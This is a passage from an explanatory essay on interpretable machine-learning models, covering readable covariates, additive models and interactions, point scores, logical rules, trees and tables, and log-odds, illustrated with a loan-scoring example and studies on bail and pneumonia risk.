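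Rossberg and colleagues ran such an experiment on the smoking data and on records of telephone customers who might switch companies. They had people rate how understandable each covariate was, then trained two versions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. One version used the five most informative covariates. The other used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. On the smoking data, the second version used age and weight in place of Gtp and serum creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

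Accuracy hardly changed. Averaged over the two groups that each model had to tell apart, it was 75.3% with the understandable covariates and 75.4% without them for the telephone customers, and 75.5% and 75.4% for the smokers. In contrast, a forest with all 24 medical covariates averaged about 83%, so the restriction to five covariates seems to have cost far more than the preference for understandable ones. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers tuned only the smaller models.)

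This is a mild test of readability, since every candidate was already among the most informative covariates and the average rating rose by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The benefit to readers was uncertain. When 60 people chose between pairs of explanations, they preferred the understandable version an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 72% for the medical data. But when 59 others rated the explanations one at a time, the scores did not differ significantly. Neither group had to show that they understood the explanations.

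Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Zewe quotes Zytek as saying that the child-protection model lost almost no performance when her team retrained it using only interpretable covariates, but gives no figures. Cava Lab's *Intelligible Predictive Models* reports that methods that search for short formulas often predict at least as well as the best unreadable models. The lab develops such methods, and its result is about whole formulas, not only covariates.

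The results for images and for tables are compatible. Someone usually chose each column of a table because it recorded something worth knowing, whereas nobody chose the pixels of an image for their meaning. Several columns also often contain similar information, so a developer can swap one for another with little loss. Even in tables, using only meaningful covariates may have another drawback. Zytek and colleagues point out that a model limited to covariates that already make sense to people can't reveal patterns that would surprise them. This matters more to a scientist looking for new causes of a disease than to a lender.

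### Familiar names for the wrong quantity

A covariate can seem to meet every condition and still mislead. Suppose a court uses a model with a covariate called "past crimes", which actually counts arrests. The police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders, and they are more likely to arrest someone for the same act in areas they patrol heavily. Or suppose a hospital measures "severity of illness" by what it spent on a patient last year. A well-insured patient with a sore knee may then appear sicker than one with heart failure who can't afford treatment.

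A judge who reads "past crimes: 3" recognises the name, knows the unit and can picture a fourth crime. She could predict the model's output correctly and say how it would change with one crime fewer. She would also rate the covariate highly on Rossberg and colleagues' questionnaire, which measures only how well people think they understand. All this would be true even if the count were wrong because two of the three arrests were mistakes.

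The Colorado model's covariates include a family's past reports, along with their outcomes. "Past reports" is an accurate name, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean past abuse, and most reports don't lead to a finding of abuse or neglect. According to Zytek and colleagues, agencies in the United States received 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2018. They investigated 56% of them and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated, which is fewer than one in ten of all reports. The model's "risk score" is easy to misread in a similar way. It is based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, which depends on what officials decide as well as on what parents do.

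Sometimes only the scale of a covariate is misleading. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a loan dataset with a covariate called "Credit Score" that runs from 18.4 to 118.65. Americans are used to credit scores between 300 and 850, so they would think 118 was a very bad score, even though it is close to the highest in the data.

Developers can also use abstract covariates to hide something on purpose. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model of reoffending that raises the risk score of black defendants, and a developer who hides this by including race in a broad covariate called "socioeconomic factors". The name is easier to read than a list of the covariates it combines, but it conceals the one that most needs attention. Abstract covariates are safest when the reader can also see what went into them.

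A better check is to ask people to work out the covariate's value. Zytek and colleagues describe a study by Yadav and colleagues, who gave 35 people online the definition and formula of each covariate and asked them to calculate its value for new data. To catch a misleading name, a researcher could withhold the definition, describe a man who was arrested twice and acquitted both times, and ask a judge what number belongs under "past crimes". If the judge answers 0 and the model's records contain a 2, the judge has misunderstood the covariate, even if its name is familiar.

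## Adding things up: weighted sums, curves and interactions

A judge who knows what "past crimes" counts still has to follow what the model does with the number. Addition is the usual standard for a combination that's easy to understand, because a reader can take in one term and ignore the rest. The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives an invented formula for a car's price that reads naturally aloud: start with $3,000, add $2,000 if it's electric, subtract $450 for every year it has been on the market, and so on. A reader who forgets the part about electric cars can still use the part about age.

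Räz traces the appeal of weighted sums to several properties, two of which matter most here. When one covariate changes and the others stay fixed, the change in the output doesn't depend on the values of the others or on where the covariate started. So a loan officer who has seen one more missed payment raise one applicant's score by 0.7 knows that another missed payment will raise anyone's score by 0.7. She could not draw that conclusion from the lender's awkward formula with the logarithm and the square root.

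### From straight lines to curves

A linear model has this form, where b is a constant, each x is a covariate and each w is its weight:

score = b + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

The original loan formula is a linear model with three covariates. Its straight lines are probably unrealistic. The first year in a job should tell a lender more than the twenty-first, but the formula subtracts 0.1 for both. A generalised additive model solves this by giving each covariate a curve instead of a weight:

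score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here f1 can be any function of x1 alone. The lender might replace "− 0.1 × years in the job" with a curve that passes through these points:

| Years in the job | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the score | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The applicant with 5 years in her job still scores 0.1. How much a year in the job changes her score now depends on which year it is, but still not on her debts or missed payments.

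Complicated methods can produce the curves without making them harder to read. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues train a separate neural network for each covariate and add up the outputs. Readers don't need to inspect the networks, because a graph of each one shows exactly what it contributes.

Curves also recover much of the accuracy that straight lines lose. In a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, the typical error in predicting California house prices was 0.73 with linear regression, 0.56 with their curves and 0.49 with an unrestricted neural network. For credit scores, the errors were 4.34, 3.49 and 3.32. Curves therefore achieved about 70% of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression on house prices and 84% on credit scores.

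### What an interaction takes away

In both kinds of model, no covariate can alter the effect of another. When one does, there is an interaction. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give a general definition. For two covariates, it means that nobody can write the output as a function of one plus a function of the other. A model with pairwise interactions adds terms that depend on two covariates at once, usually for only a few of the possible pairs:

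score = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn) + f12(x1, x2) + …

Suppose the lender decides that missed payments are a worse sign in people who already owe a lot:

risk score = −2 + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt − 0.1 × years in the job + 0.01 × missed payments × debt

Debt is still a percentage of income, and the usual applicant again scores 0.1. To see what a missed payment does, a reader can collect the terms that contain it, as Jaccard and colleagues suggest in a work that Tsang and colleagues cite. This gives (0.3 + 0.01 × debt) × missed payments. The term 0.3 × missed payments alone therefore gives the correct effect only for people without debts. One more missed payment adds 0.3 to their score, but it adds 0.7 for somebody with debts at 40% of income and 1.1 for somebody with debts at 80%.

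The lender also can no longer give every applicant the same advice about debt. Cutting debts from 40% to 30% of income now lowers the score by 0.5 for an applicant with two missed payments, but by 0.3 for one with none. The effect of job tenure is as easy to read as before, because job tenure is not part of the interaction.

Readers can understand a few interactions if they are plotted. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used 46 covariates to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its method fits a curve for each covariate, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors. It kept 10 pairs, each of which can be shown as a coloured map. In the map for age and cancer, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, as expected. Among those with cancer, it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood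 cancers differ from adult ones.

The ten interactions hardly improved the predictions. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing achieves 50%. The weighted sum achieved 84.3%, the curves 85.4%, and the curves with interactions 85.8%. A random forest, which nobody can read, achieved 84.6%.

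Some interactions exist only because of the scale on which effects are combined. In an example from *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, a small red gemstone costs $100, a small blue one $200, a big red one $300 and a big blue one $600. An additive model starts at $100, adds $100 for blue and $200 for big, and then has to add another $200 if the stone is both. A multiplicative model has no interaction, because blue doubles the price and big triples it. For the same reason, the loan model's terms add up in log-odds but not in the probability that the lender calculates from them.

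But additive models are not always easy to understand. In a paper subtitled *Simple isn't easy*, Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more covariates, a larger model, more complicated curves, and interactions that are more complex or involve more covariates. He sees no general way to trade these off. An additive model can have jagged curves, while a model with interactions may consist of only a few straight pieces. A small decision tree can be readable even if it contains interactions among several covariates, because each step is a yes-or-no question.

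Even when a single curve is easy to read, it can be hard to tell which of its bumps mean something. In the pneumonia model, the risk curve for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly until 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the first jump has to do with retirement. They can't tell whether the second reflects how doctors treat very old patients or is an accident of the data.

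### Points instead of weights

A weighted sum may be easy to understand and still tiresome to calculate. Point scores replace the weights with small whole numbers that people can add in their heads. In *Simple rules for complex decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues propose a way to construct them, which they call select-regress-and-round:

1. Select a few covariates, by repeatedly adding whichever one most improves the fit.
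2. Fit a logistic regression with only these covariates, using a method that shrinks the weights and may set some to zero.
3. Divide each weight by the largest one (ignoring minus signs), multiply by a chosen maximum, such as 3, and round to the nearest whole number.

The loan model already has three covariates and their weights, so only the rounding remains. But rounding 0.7, 0.03 and −0.1 directly gives 3, 0 and 0 points. Debt and job tenure vanish, because one percentage point of debt and one year in a job are small units. Jung and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using covariates that are either 0 or 1, such as "aged 26 to 30". The lender can avoid it by choosing larger units first:

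| Covariate | New unit | Weight per unit | Weight × 3 ÷ 0.7 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 payment | 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Debt | 20% of income | 0.6 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Years in the job | 5 years | −0.5 | −2.14 | −2 |

The usual applicant gets 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 points. If the lender refuses everyone with an original score above 0, the equivalent limit is about 8.6 points, so it refuses her under both the original score and the rounded points. But if it had counted debt in steps of 10% of income, each step would have rounded to 1 point, and she would have had 8 points and got the loan. Rounding can change the decision for people near the limit, so a lender should test its units and its limit on past cases.

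Jung and colleagues tried the method on 165,000 criminal cases from a large city, all for nonviolent offences. Judges had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial or to demand bail, which many defendants can't pay. The rule estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, using only age and earlier missed dates:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
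| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A reader can quickly see that it releases anyone who has never missed a court date, since age alone gives at most 8 points, and that it also releases everyone over 50, however many dates they have missed. Some judges might want to change how it treats people over 50.

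According to the study's estimates, this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, whereas the judges released 69%. The share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The two-covariate rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest with 64 covariates. The judges were inconsistent, with some releasing over 90% of defendants and others only half.

These figures are estimates because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Judges may also have noticed things that the records leave out. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed an unrecorded trait that doubles a defendant's odds of release and either doubles or halves the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimated rates of missed court dates by half a percentage point, and a trait that triples the odds changed them by about one point.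 Both changes are small but larger than the predicted rise of 0.3 points, so the rule might lead to somewhat more missed dates than the study suggests.

How much discretion judges should keep depends on more than accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual decisions are especially desirable when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, is unavailable for training an algorithm.

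Jung and colleagues also tested the method on 22 public datasets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and wine, with between 11 and 93 covariates each. Rules with at most five covariates and weights from −3 to 3 did about as well as logistic regression with all the covariates. The rules had an average AUC of 87%, against 92% for random forests, which means the rules put 13 pairs in a hundred in the wrong order and the forests 8. Rounding accounted for less than one percentage point of the loss. The researchers left out image recognition and other problems that people could not plausibly learn to solve from the given covariates.

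To explain why such crude rules work, they treat selection and rounding as random noise added to the scores of a full model. If the scores and the noise follow bell curves, then:

new AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old AUC) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noise ratio γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, such as people who default. An AUC of 90% falls to about 87% if γ is 0.25, and to 82% if γ is 1. Moderate errors in the scores leave most people in the same order, but large errors lower the AUC substantially.

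### How people combine cues

People may find additive models natural if they already combine information by adding it. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to judge something from several cues, such as a patient's illness from several symptoms. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite extensive evidence that people tend to add when they consider cues deliberately, one after another. In their own studies of combining risks, people used various additive shortcuts that were surprisingly accurate, but they consistently combined the risks correctly only when the problem was framed as addition. Adding often gives nearly the right answer. If two independent risks are 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one happens is 28%, and adding gives 30%. If the risks are 60% and 70%, the chance is 88%, but adding gives an impossible 130%.

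In two experiments reported in *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*, Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues found that people rely on addition more when the cues are numbers than when they are words. A loan officer who sees only numbers might therefore add the separate effects of missed payments and debt, even when the model contains an interaction between them.

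*Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) describes a theory in which people fall back on recalling similar cases when a task is not additive. An officer who does this might predict the model's scores well by remembering past applicants, without understanding the interaction.

Curves seem to cause less trouble. In *Information Integration in Multiple-Cue Judgments*, Brehmer and Slovic tested whether the strain of combining several cues makes people treat curved relationships as straight. Their three experiments did not support this idea, a mildly encouraging result for generalised additive models.

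Experts don't always combine factors by adding them up, though. According to *Man and machine* (2026), Dhami and Ayton found that a rule with only two factors best fitted the bail decisions of 75.5% of the judges they tested. Under that kind of rule, a factor in the defendant's favour can't offset one against him, whereas in a sum it could.

These studies all examine how people make their own judgements. They support additive models only indirectly, because someone may add by habit and still misread a formula, or decide by simple rules and still read a sum easily.

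### Blood pressure plus temperature

Some researchers deny that weighted sums are usually interpretable. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, point out that medicine has no use for the sum of a patient's blood pressure and temperature. They call an explanation a quasi-explanation if it contains terms that are foreign to the field, and they think a sum of unlike quantities can only be a quasi-explanation. They also doubt that a weighted sum of the two standard blood pressure readings means anything, even though both are the same kind of quantity.

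Each weight in the loan formula converts its covariate into points of risk score, much as prices convert kilos of apples and litres of milk into money. The formula then adds those points, rather than adding payments to years. The comparison is imperfect because shoppers know what money is, whereas few loan applicants have heard of log-odds, the unit of the score. They may understand the individual terms but not the total.

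Kovalerchuk and colleagues are right that people often misread weights as measures of importance. In their example, a model sorts objects by length and by mass in kilograms. Length looks less important than mass if it is measured in decimetres and more important if it is measured in metres, although the model makes the same predictions. Similarly, the loan formula's weight for debt is 0.03 if debt is a percentage of income but 3 if it is a fraction, and the larger weight makes debt look far more important than missed payments.

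Showing contributions instead of weights avoids this mistake. The applicant's missed payments add 1.4 to her score, her debts add 1.2 and her years in the job subtract 0.5, whatever units the covariates are measured in. Caruana and colleagues draw all the curves of the pneumonia model on the same vertical scale so that readers can compare them.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer to replace the sum with a set of stepwise rules, each giving a range for every covariate and the resulting decision. A user then sees only the rule that covers her case, in ordinary units. They accept that the full set of rules may be much longer than the formula. They also say that comparing the importance of covariates still requires an expert to decide how large a difference in each one is meaningful.

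### Covariates that rarely move alone

A weight describes what happens when one covariate changes and the others stay fixed, but in practice covariates often change together. An applicant who earns 36,000 a year and skips a repayment of 600 has one more missed payment and also owes 600 more than she otherwise would, about 1.7% of her income. Her score therefore rises by 0.75, instead of the 0.7 that the missed payment alone would add.

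The difference can be much larger. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. One patient had been admitted 4 times in the last 3 months, 10 in 6 months, 19 in a year and 40 in all. These four counts added 0.21, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 to the patient's risk score. Each count has its own graph, but another admission raises all four at once. A doctor who looks only at the graph for the last 3 months will underestimate how much another admission adds to the score.

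Because the model is additive, she can solve this by adding up the changes on all four graphs. The problem is harder when covariates usually, but not necessarily, change together. If nearly all borrowers with high debts had also missed payments, the lender could not tell from its records which of the two should get the weight. Two samples of borrowers might then produce quite different weights but almost the same predictions.

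Räz sets similar worries about linear models aside because he is concerned only with understanding the function itself. That understanding is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the formula does. But an applicant asking for advice wants to know what will happen if she changes something in her life, so she also needs to know what else will change with it.

### The asthma term

People can read a sum correctly and still be surprised by what is in it. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because doctors had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked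 so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home patients who needed that treatment.

The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 86% on one dataset, against 77% for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong with them. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

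Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their later model with curves. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk in that model, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on this work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern without anyone noticing.

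The case is a good argument for readable sums, but it also shows that readers need outside knowledge to interpret them. The graph for asthma shows a lower risk but not the reason for it, so somebody who doesn't know how hospitals treat asthmatics might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Experts can repair the model by deleting the term or redrawing its graph, but this may not remove the whole problem, because wheezing is another of the 46 covariates and its term could reflect some of the same pattern.

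Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original version is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they usually get, whereas a doctor has to decide whether to give them that care.

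## Logic: rules, trees and tables

The rule that asthmatics with pneumonia have a lower risk was an if-then statement, not a term in a sum. Models made of such statements use logic to combine their covariates. A threshold turns a number into a condition that is true or false, such as "debt under 40% of income". AND requires two conditions to both be true, OR requires at least one to be true, and NOT reverses a condition.

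Suppose the lender drops its formula and adopts this rule:

lend if (no missed payments AND debt under 40%) OR (over five years in the job AND debt under 40%)

Both brackets contain the condition on debt, so the lender can state it once, just as 3 × 7 + 5 × 7 equals (3 + 5) × 7:

lend if debt under 40% AND (no missed payments OR over five years in the job)

The two versions give every applicant the same answer, but the second needs three conditions instead of four. It also makes it obvious that nobody with debts of 40% or more gets a loan.

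A refused applicant wants to know the opposite rule. To get it, the lender reverses each condition and swaps AND with OR:

refuse if debt 40% or more OR (some missed payments AND five years or less in the job)

### One rule in four layouts

A rule set is a collection of separate if-then statements. The lender's would have two: "if debt is under 40% and there are no missed payments, lend" and "if debt is under 40% and the applicant has over five years in the job, lend". The lender refuses everyone else. Each statement is true by itself, so a reader can read them in any order.

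In a rule list, the order matters:

1. If debt is 40% or more, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there are no missed payments, lend.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has over five years in the job, lend.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The list avoids repeating the condition on debt, but someone who reads only the third line will think that a long-serving employee can borrow no matter how much she owes. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted rule sets more accurately and quickly than rule lists.

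A decision tree asks the same questions as branches: first about debt, then about missed payments, then about the job. (A spreadsheet user would write it as one IF function inside another.) A decision table gives each combination of answers a row:

| Debt under 40%? | No missed payments? | Over five years in the job? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Any | Lend |
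| Yes | No | Yes | Lend |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |

Every applicant matches exactly one row, and a reader can check that no combination is missing.

### Exclusive-or

Simple logic is close to addition. If each true condition earns one point, "A AND B" means two points and "A OR B" means at least one. Exclusive-or, which requires exactly one of two conditions to be true, is different. Suppose the lender looks for false or outdated information by comparing what applicants say with tax records:

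investigate if (applicant claims a job AND records show none) OR (applicant claims no job AND records show one)

This has four conditions, with no common part to factor out. A claim to have a job is suspicious for one applicant and reassuring for another, so neither covariate has a separate effect for a reader to learn.

No point score can reproduce this rule. Suppose a claimed job is worth p points, a recorded job is worth q points, and the lender investigates anyone with more than t points. An applicant with neither has 0 points and must not be investigated, so t can't be negative. An applicant with only one of the two must be investigated, so p and q are each greater than t. An applicant with both then has p + q points, which is also more than t, so the lender would investigate people whose claims and records agree.

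Most readers can still understand this example because "the records disagree" is a familiar idea. They would find it harder if the two conditions were about age and postcode.

### Which categories are hard to learn

Psychologists have long studied how hard people find different logical combinations. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) asked people to learn categories of objects with three yes-or-no features. Each category contained four of the eight possible combinations of features. There are only six types of such categories, if those that differ only by swapping or reversing features count as the same type.

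Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category is difficult to the extent that its shortest logical formula is long. He counted a condition each time it appears, so the lender's rule has length 3. The table gives his lengths for the six types, and the lengths of the shortest formulas that use only AND, OR and NOT:

| Type | An object belongs if | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
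|---|---|---|---|
| I | A is true | 1 | 1 |
| II | A and B are both true or both false | 4 | 4 |
| III | B is false when C is true, and A is false when C is false | 6 | 4 |
| IV | At most one of A, B and C is true | 6 | 5 |
| V | A is true exactly when B and C both are | 6 | 6 |
| VI | None or exactly two of A, B and C are true | 10 | 10 |

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest. Feldman's lengths follow this order exactly.

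Two of Feldman's formulas are longer than necessary, though. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard in general, so Feldman used shortcuts such as factoring. Type III can be written as "(NOT A AND NOT C) OR (NOT B AND C)", with four conditions, and type IV as "(NOT A AND (NOT B OR NOT C)) OR (NOT B AND NOT C)", with five. With these lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, and types III to V should differ in difficulty. The theory still gets the easiest and hardest types right, but the match is no longer exact.

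A formula's length also depends on which operations it may use. If exclusive-or counts as a single operation, type VI needs only three conditions, yet people find it the hardest type. Type IV takes five conditions as a logical formula but is very simple as a point score, where each true condition adds one point and the total must exceed one.

Feldman went beyond these six types, testing 41 types with three or four features on 215 people. Participants saw pictures of amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as shape and size, and had to learn which belonged to a new species. They viewed all the members and non-members on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. They did worse as the formulas got longer, and better when the members were the smaller group. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in performance.

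The second factor may explain the older finding that people learn categories defined by AND more easily than those defined by OR. Both have length 2, but "A AND B" covers one of four combinations and "A OR B" covers three. If this carries over to reading rules, the lender should describe whichever group covers fewer combinations. The lender's rule accepts three of the eight combinations of its conditions, so "lend if" should be slightly easier to read than "refuse if".

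But Feldman's participants had to find the rule from examples in a few seconds, whereas a loan officer gets it in writing and can keep looking at it. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted its restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other concepts. Many everyday concepts don't have a strict definition. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), who include Feldman, describe his experiments and those of Shepard and colleagues as the high point of an approach that measured concepts by their logical form, and then turn to a second wave of research.

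### Misreading "and", and preferring longer rules

People can misread the words in even a short formula. For example, "He invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested how much such misreadings affect people's judgments of rules that a computer has learned.

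In one study, people online compared a shorter and a longer rule and chose the more plausible one. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally reliable. Across 1,002 judgements, people tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, but length made no clear difference for rules about films or traffic accidents.

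For a second group, the entrance quiz included questions in which one rule had conditions that can't all be true. The failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for the cities and from 13% to 44% for the mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for the cities but remained for the mushrooms, where the correlation between length and preference fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading "and" is therefore common enough to worry a lender, but it doesn't fully explain why people prefer longer rules.

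Another possible reason is that a longer rule can give a fuller picture. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but a list that includes its size, tusks and grey skin describes the animal better. Fürnkranz and colleagues also recount an older study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The doctors preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, with a weight for every covariate.

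However, people's preferences are a poor guide to how reliable a rule is. In a third experiment, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films. One rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less certain because it comes from so few films. Adding conditions usually makes a rule cover fewer cases, so a longer rule may impress people with a success rate that is partly due to luck.

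All three experiments measured what people find convincing, not how well they can apply a rule to new cases. A lender could make its rule more persuasive by adding conditions that nearly every applicant meets, but this would only give its staff more to check.

### Comparing tables, trees and text

The best-known comparison of layouts is *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), which tested decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions can contain weighted sums. Participants had to classify a case, check whether a statement agreed with the model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables, and most voted tables the easiest to use.

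Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of these layouts. The models also had only two possible outcomes. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the study doesn't report whether the students knew anything about the subject of the models. The study is therefore good evidence about beginners making fairly simple decisions, but weaker evidence about experienced underwriters.

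Other studies reached different conclusions. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Subramanian and colleagues found trees better than tables when people simulated investment strategies, and another study found structured text better than both when people had to identify the conditions for a given action. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* reports that people rated trees clearly more understandable than tables, three-dimensional graphs and lists of weights. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents software for displaying rules, therefore reports no consensus that trees are best.

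Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. A loan officer can follow a tree from an applicant's details to a decision, one question at a time. An applicant who wants a loan starts from the decision and looks for the conditions that lead to it, which are easier to find in text that lists them under "lend if". An auditor can compare two versions of a policy row by row if they are tables, but two trees with the same questions in a different order may look unrelated.

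In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) varied how rules looked on the page and found that some of these smaller design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules but hardly changed how often they were right.

### Following one path through a large tree

A tree can grow too large for any layout to make it readable. Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that such a tree can still be useful to a reader who is interested in only one part, because she can ignore most of it. For example, an applicant needs only the questions on her own path through the tree.

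Piltaver and colleagues provide some support for this. They asked 69 people, including novices and experts in data mining, 98 questions about trees. The depth of the deepest endpoint needed to answer a question mattered more than any other property they studied, including the number of endpoints. But their trees had at most 11 endpoints, so the study can't show that people follow a path equally well through a tree with a thousand endpoints.

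A path also says less about the reasons for a decision than it seems to. The lender could express its rule as a tree that starts with the job:

- Over five years in the job?
  - Yes: is debt under 40%? If so, lend; if not, refuse.
  - No: any missed payments?
    - Yes: refuse.
    - No: is debt under 40%? If so, lend; if not, refuse.

One applicant has eight years in her job and debts at 50% of her income. Her path through the tree is "over five years in the job, debt 40% or more, refuse", but her time in the job made no difference, because the lender refuses everyone with debts that high. Another applicant has two years in his job, one missed payment and debts at 60%. His path doesn't mention debt. If he reapplies after more than five years in the job, the lender will refuse him because of his debts.

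The first question in this tree is also misleading. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to assume that the covariate at the top of a tree was the most important. In this tree, debt matters more than the covariate at the top. Moving debt across its threshold changes the decision in three of the four combinations of the other two conditions, while changing either of those conditions changes the decision in only one of four.

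The question about debt appears twice, even though the rule needs it only once. In *Decision diagrams in machine learning*, Mues, Baesens and colleagues (2004) studied credit-risk data and identified such repetition as a main drawback of trees, because it can make them too large for the experts who have to validate them. A decision diagram avoids this repetition by drawing the repeated part once and connecting several branches to it.

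How serious these problems are depends on what the reader wants to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability (knowing the reasons for one decision) from global interpretability (knowing a model's general patterns), and suggest that the second matters for detecting bias. An auditor who suspects that the lender disadvantages young people has to compare all the paths on which job tenure makes a difference, and she can't identify them from any single path. A weighted sum of 300 covariates is also too long to take in, but each of its terms applies to every applicant, while a path applies only to the applicants who follow it.

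Software can find some of what a reader misses in a tree. Sokol and Vogt suggest comparing neighbouring endpoints to find a small change that would alter a decision, or extracting a few short rules from a large tree. These methods work from the tree itself, so they can be accurate. But the reader then needs software to get an overview of a model that was supposed to be readable without it.

### Either side of a cut-off

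The usual applicant has 2 missed payments, debts at exactly 40% of her income and exactly 5 years in her job. She would not get the loan under the new rule. She would get it if her debts were 39% of her income and she had been in the job for one more month, but neither change alone would be enough. In the original formula, the two changes together would lower her score by only about 0.04.

The rule also treats very different people alike. It approves loans for both someone with no debts, no missed payments and 30 years in her job, and someone with debts at 39%, 12 missed payments and five years and one month in his. The original formula gives them scores of −5 and about 7.

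A lender needs a cut-off to reach a yes-or-no decision. The original formula applies its cut-off, a score of 0, after adding everything up, so covariates can offset one another and the score shows how close the decision was. The rule applies a cut-off to each covariate first and, like binning, discards how far each value is from the cut-off. An officer who sees "debt under 40%: no" without the actual figure can't tell whether the applicant is over the limit by one euro or by a year's salary.

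## Exponentials, logarithms and odds

The lender's original formula avoids such jumps, but most people can't use its score until it is converted to a probability. The conversion follows a curve, so the same weight can produce a large change in one applicant's probability of default and a small change in another's.

### From a score to a probability

The odds of default are the probability p that a borrower defaults divided by the probability that she doesn't, or p ÷ (1 − p). If three in four borrowers like her default, the odds are 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is the power of e that equals them. (The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, because e^1.1 is about 3.)

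Statisticians use log-odds because a weighted sum can produce any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds can also take any value, so every score corresponds to a possible probability. To find it, the lender works backwards:

odds = e^score

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The usual applicant scores 0.1, so her odds are e^0.1, or about 1.105, and her probability of default is 1.105 ÷ 2.105 = 52.5%.

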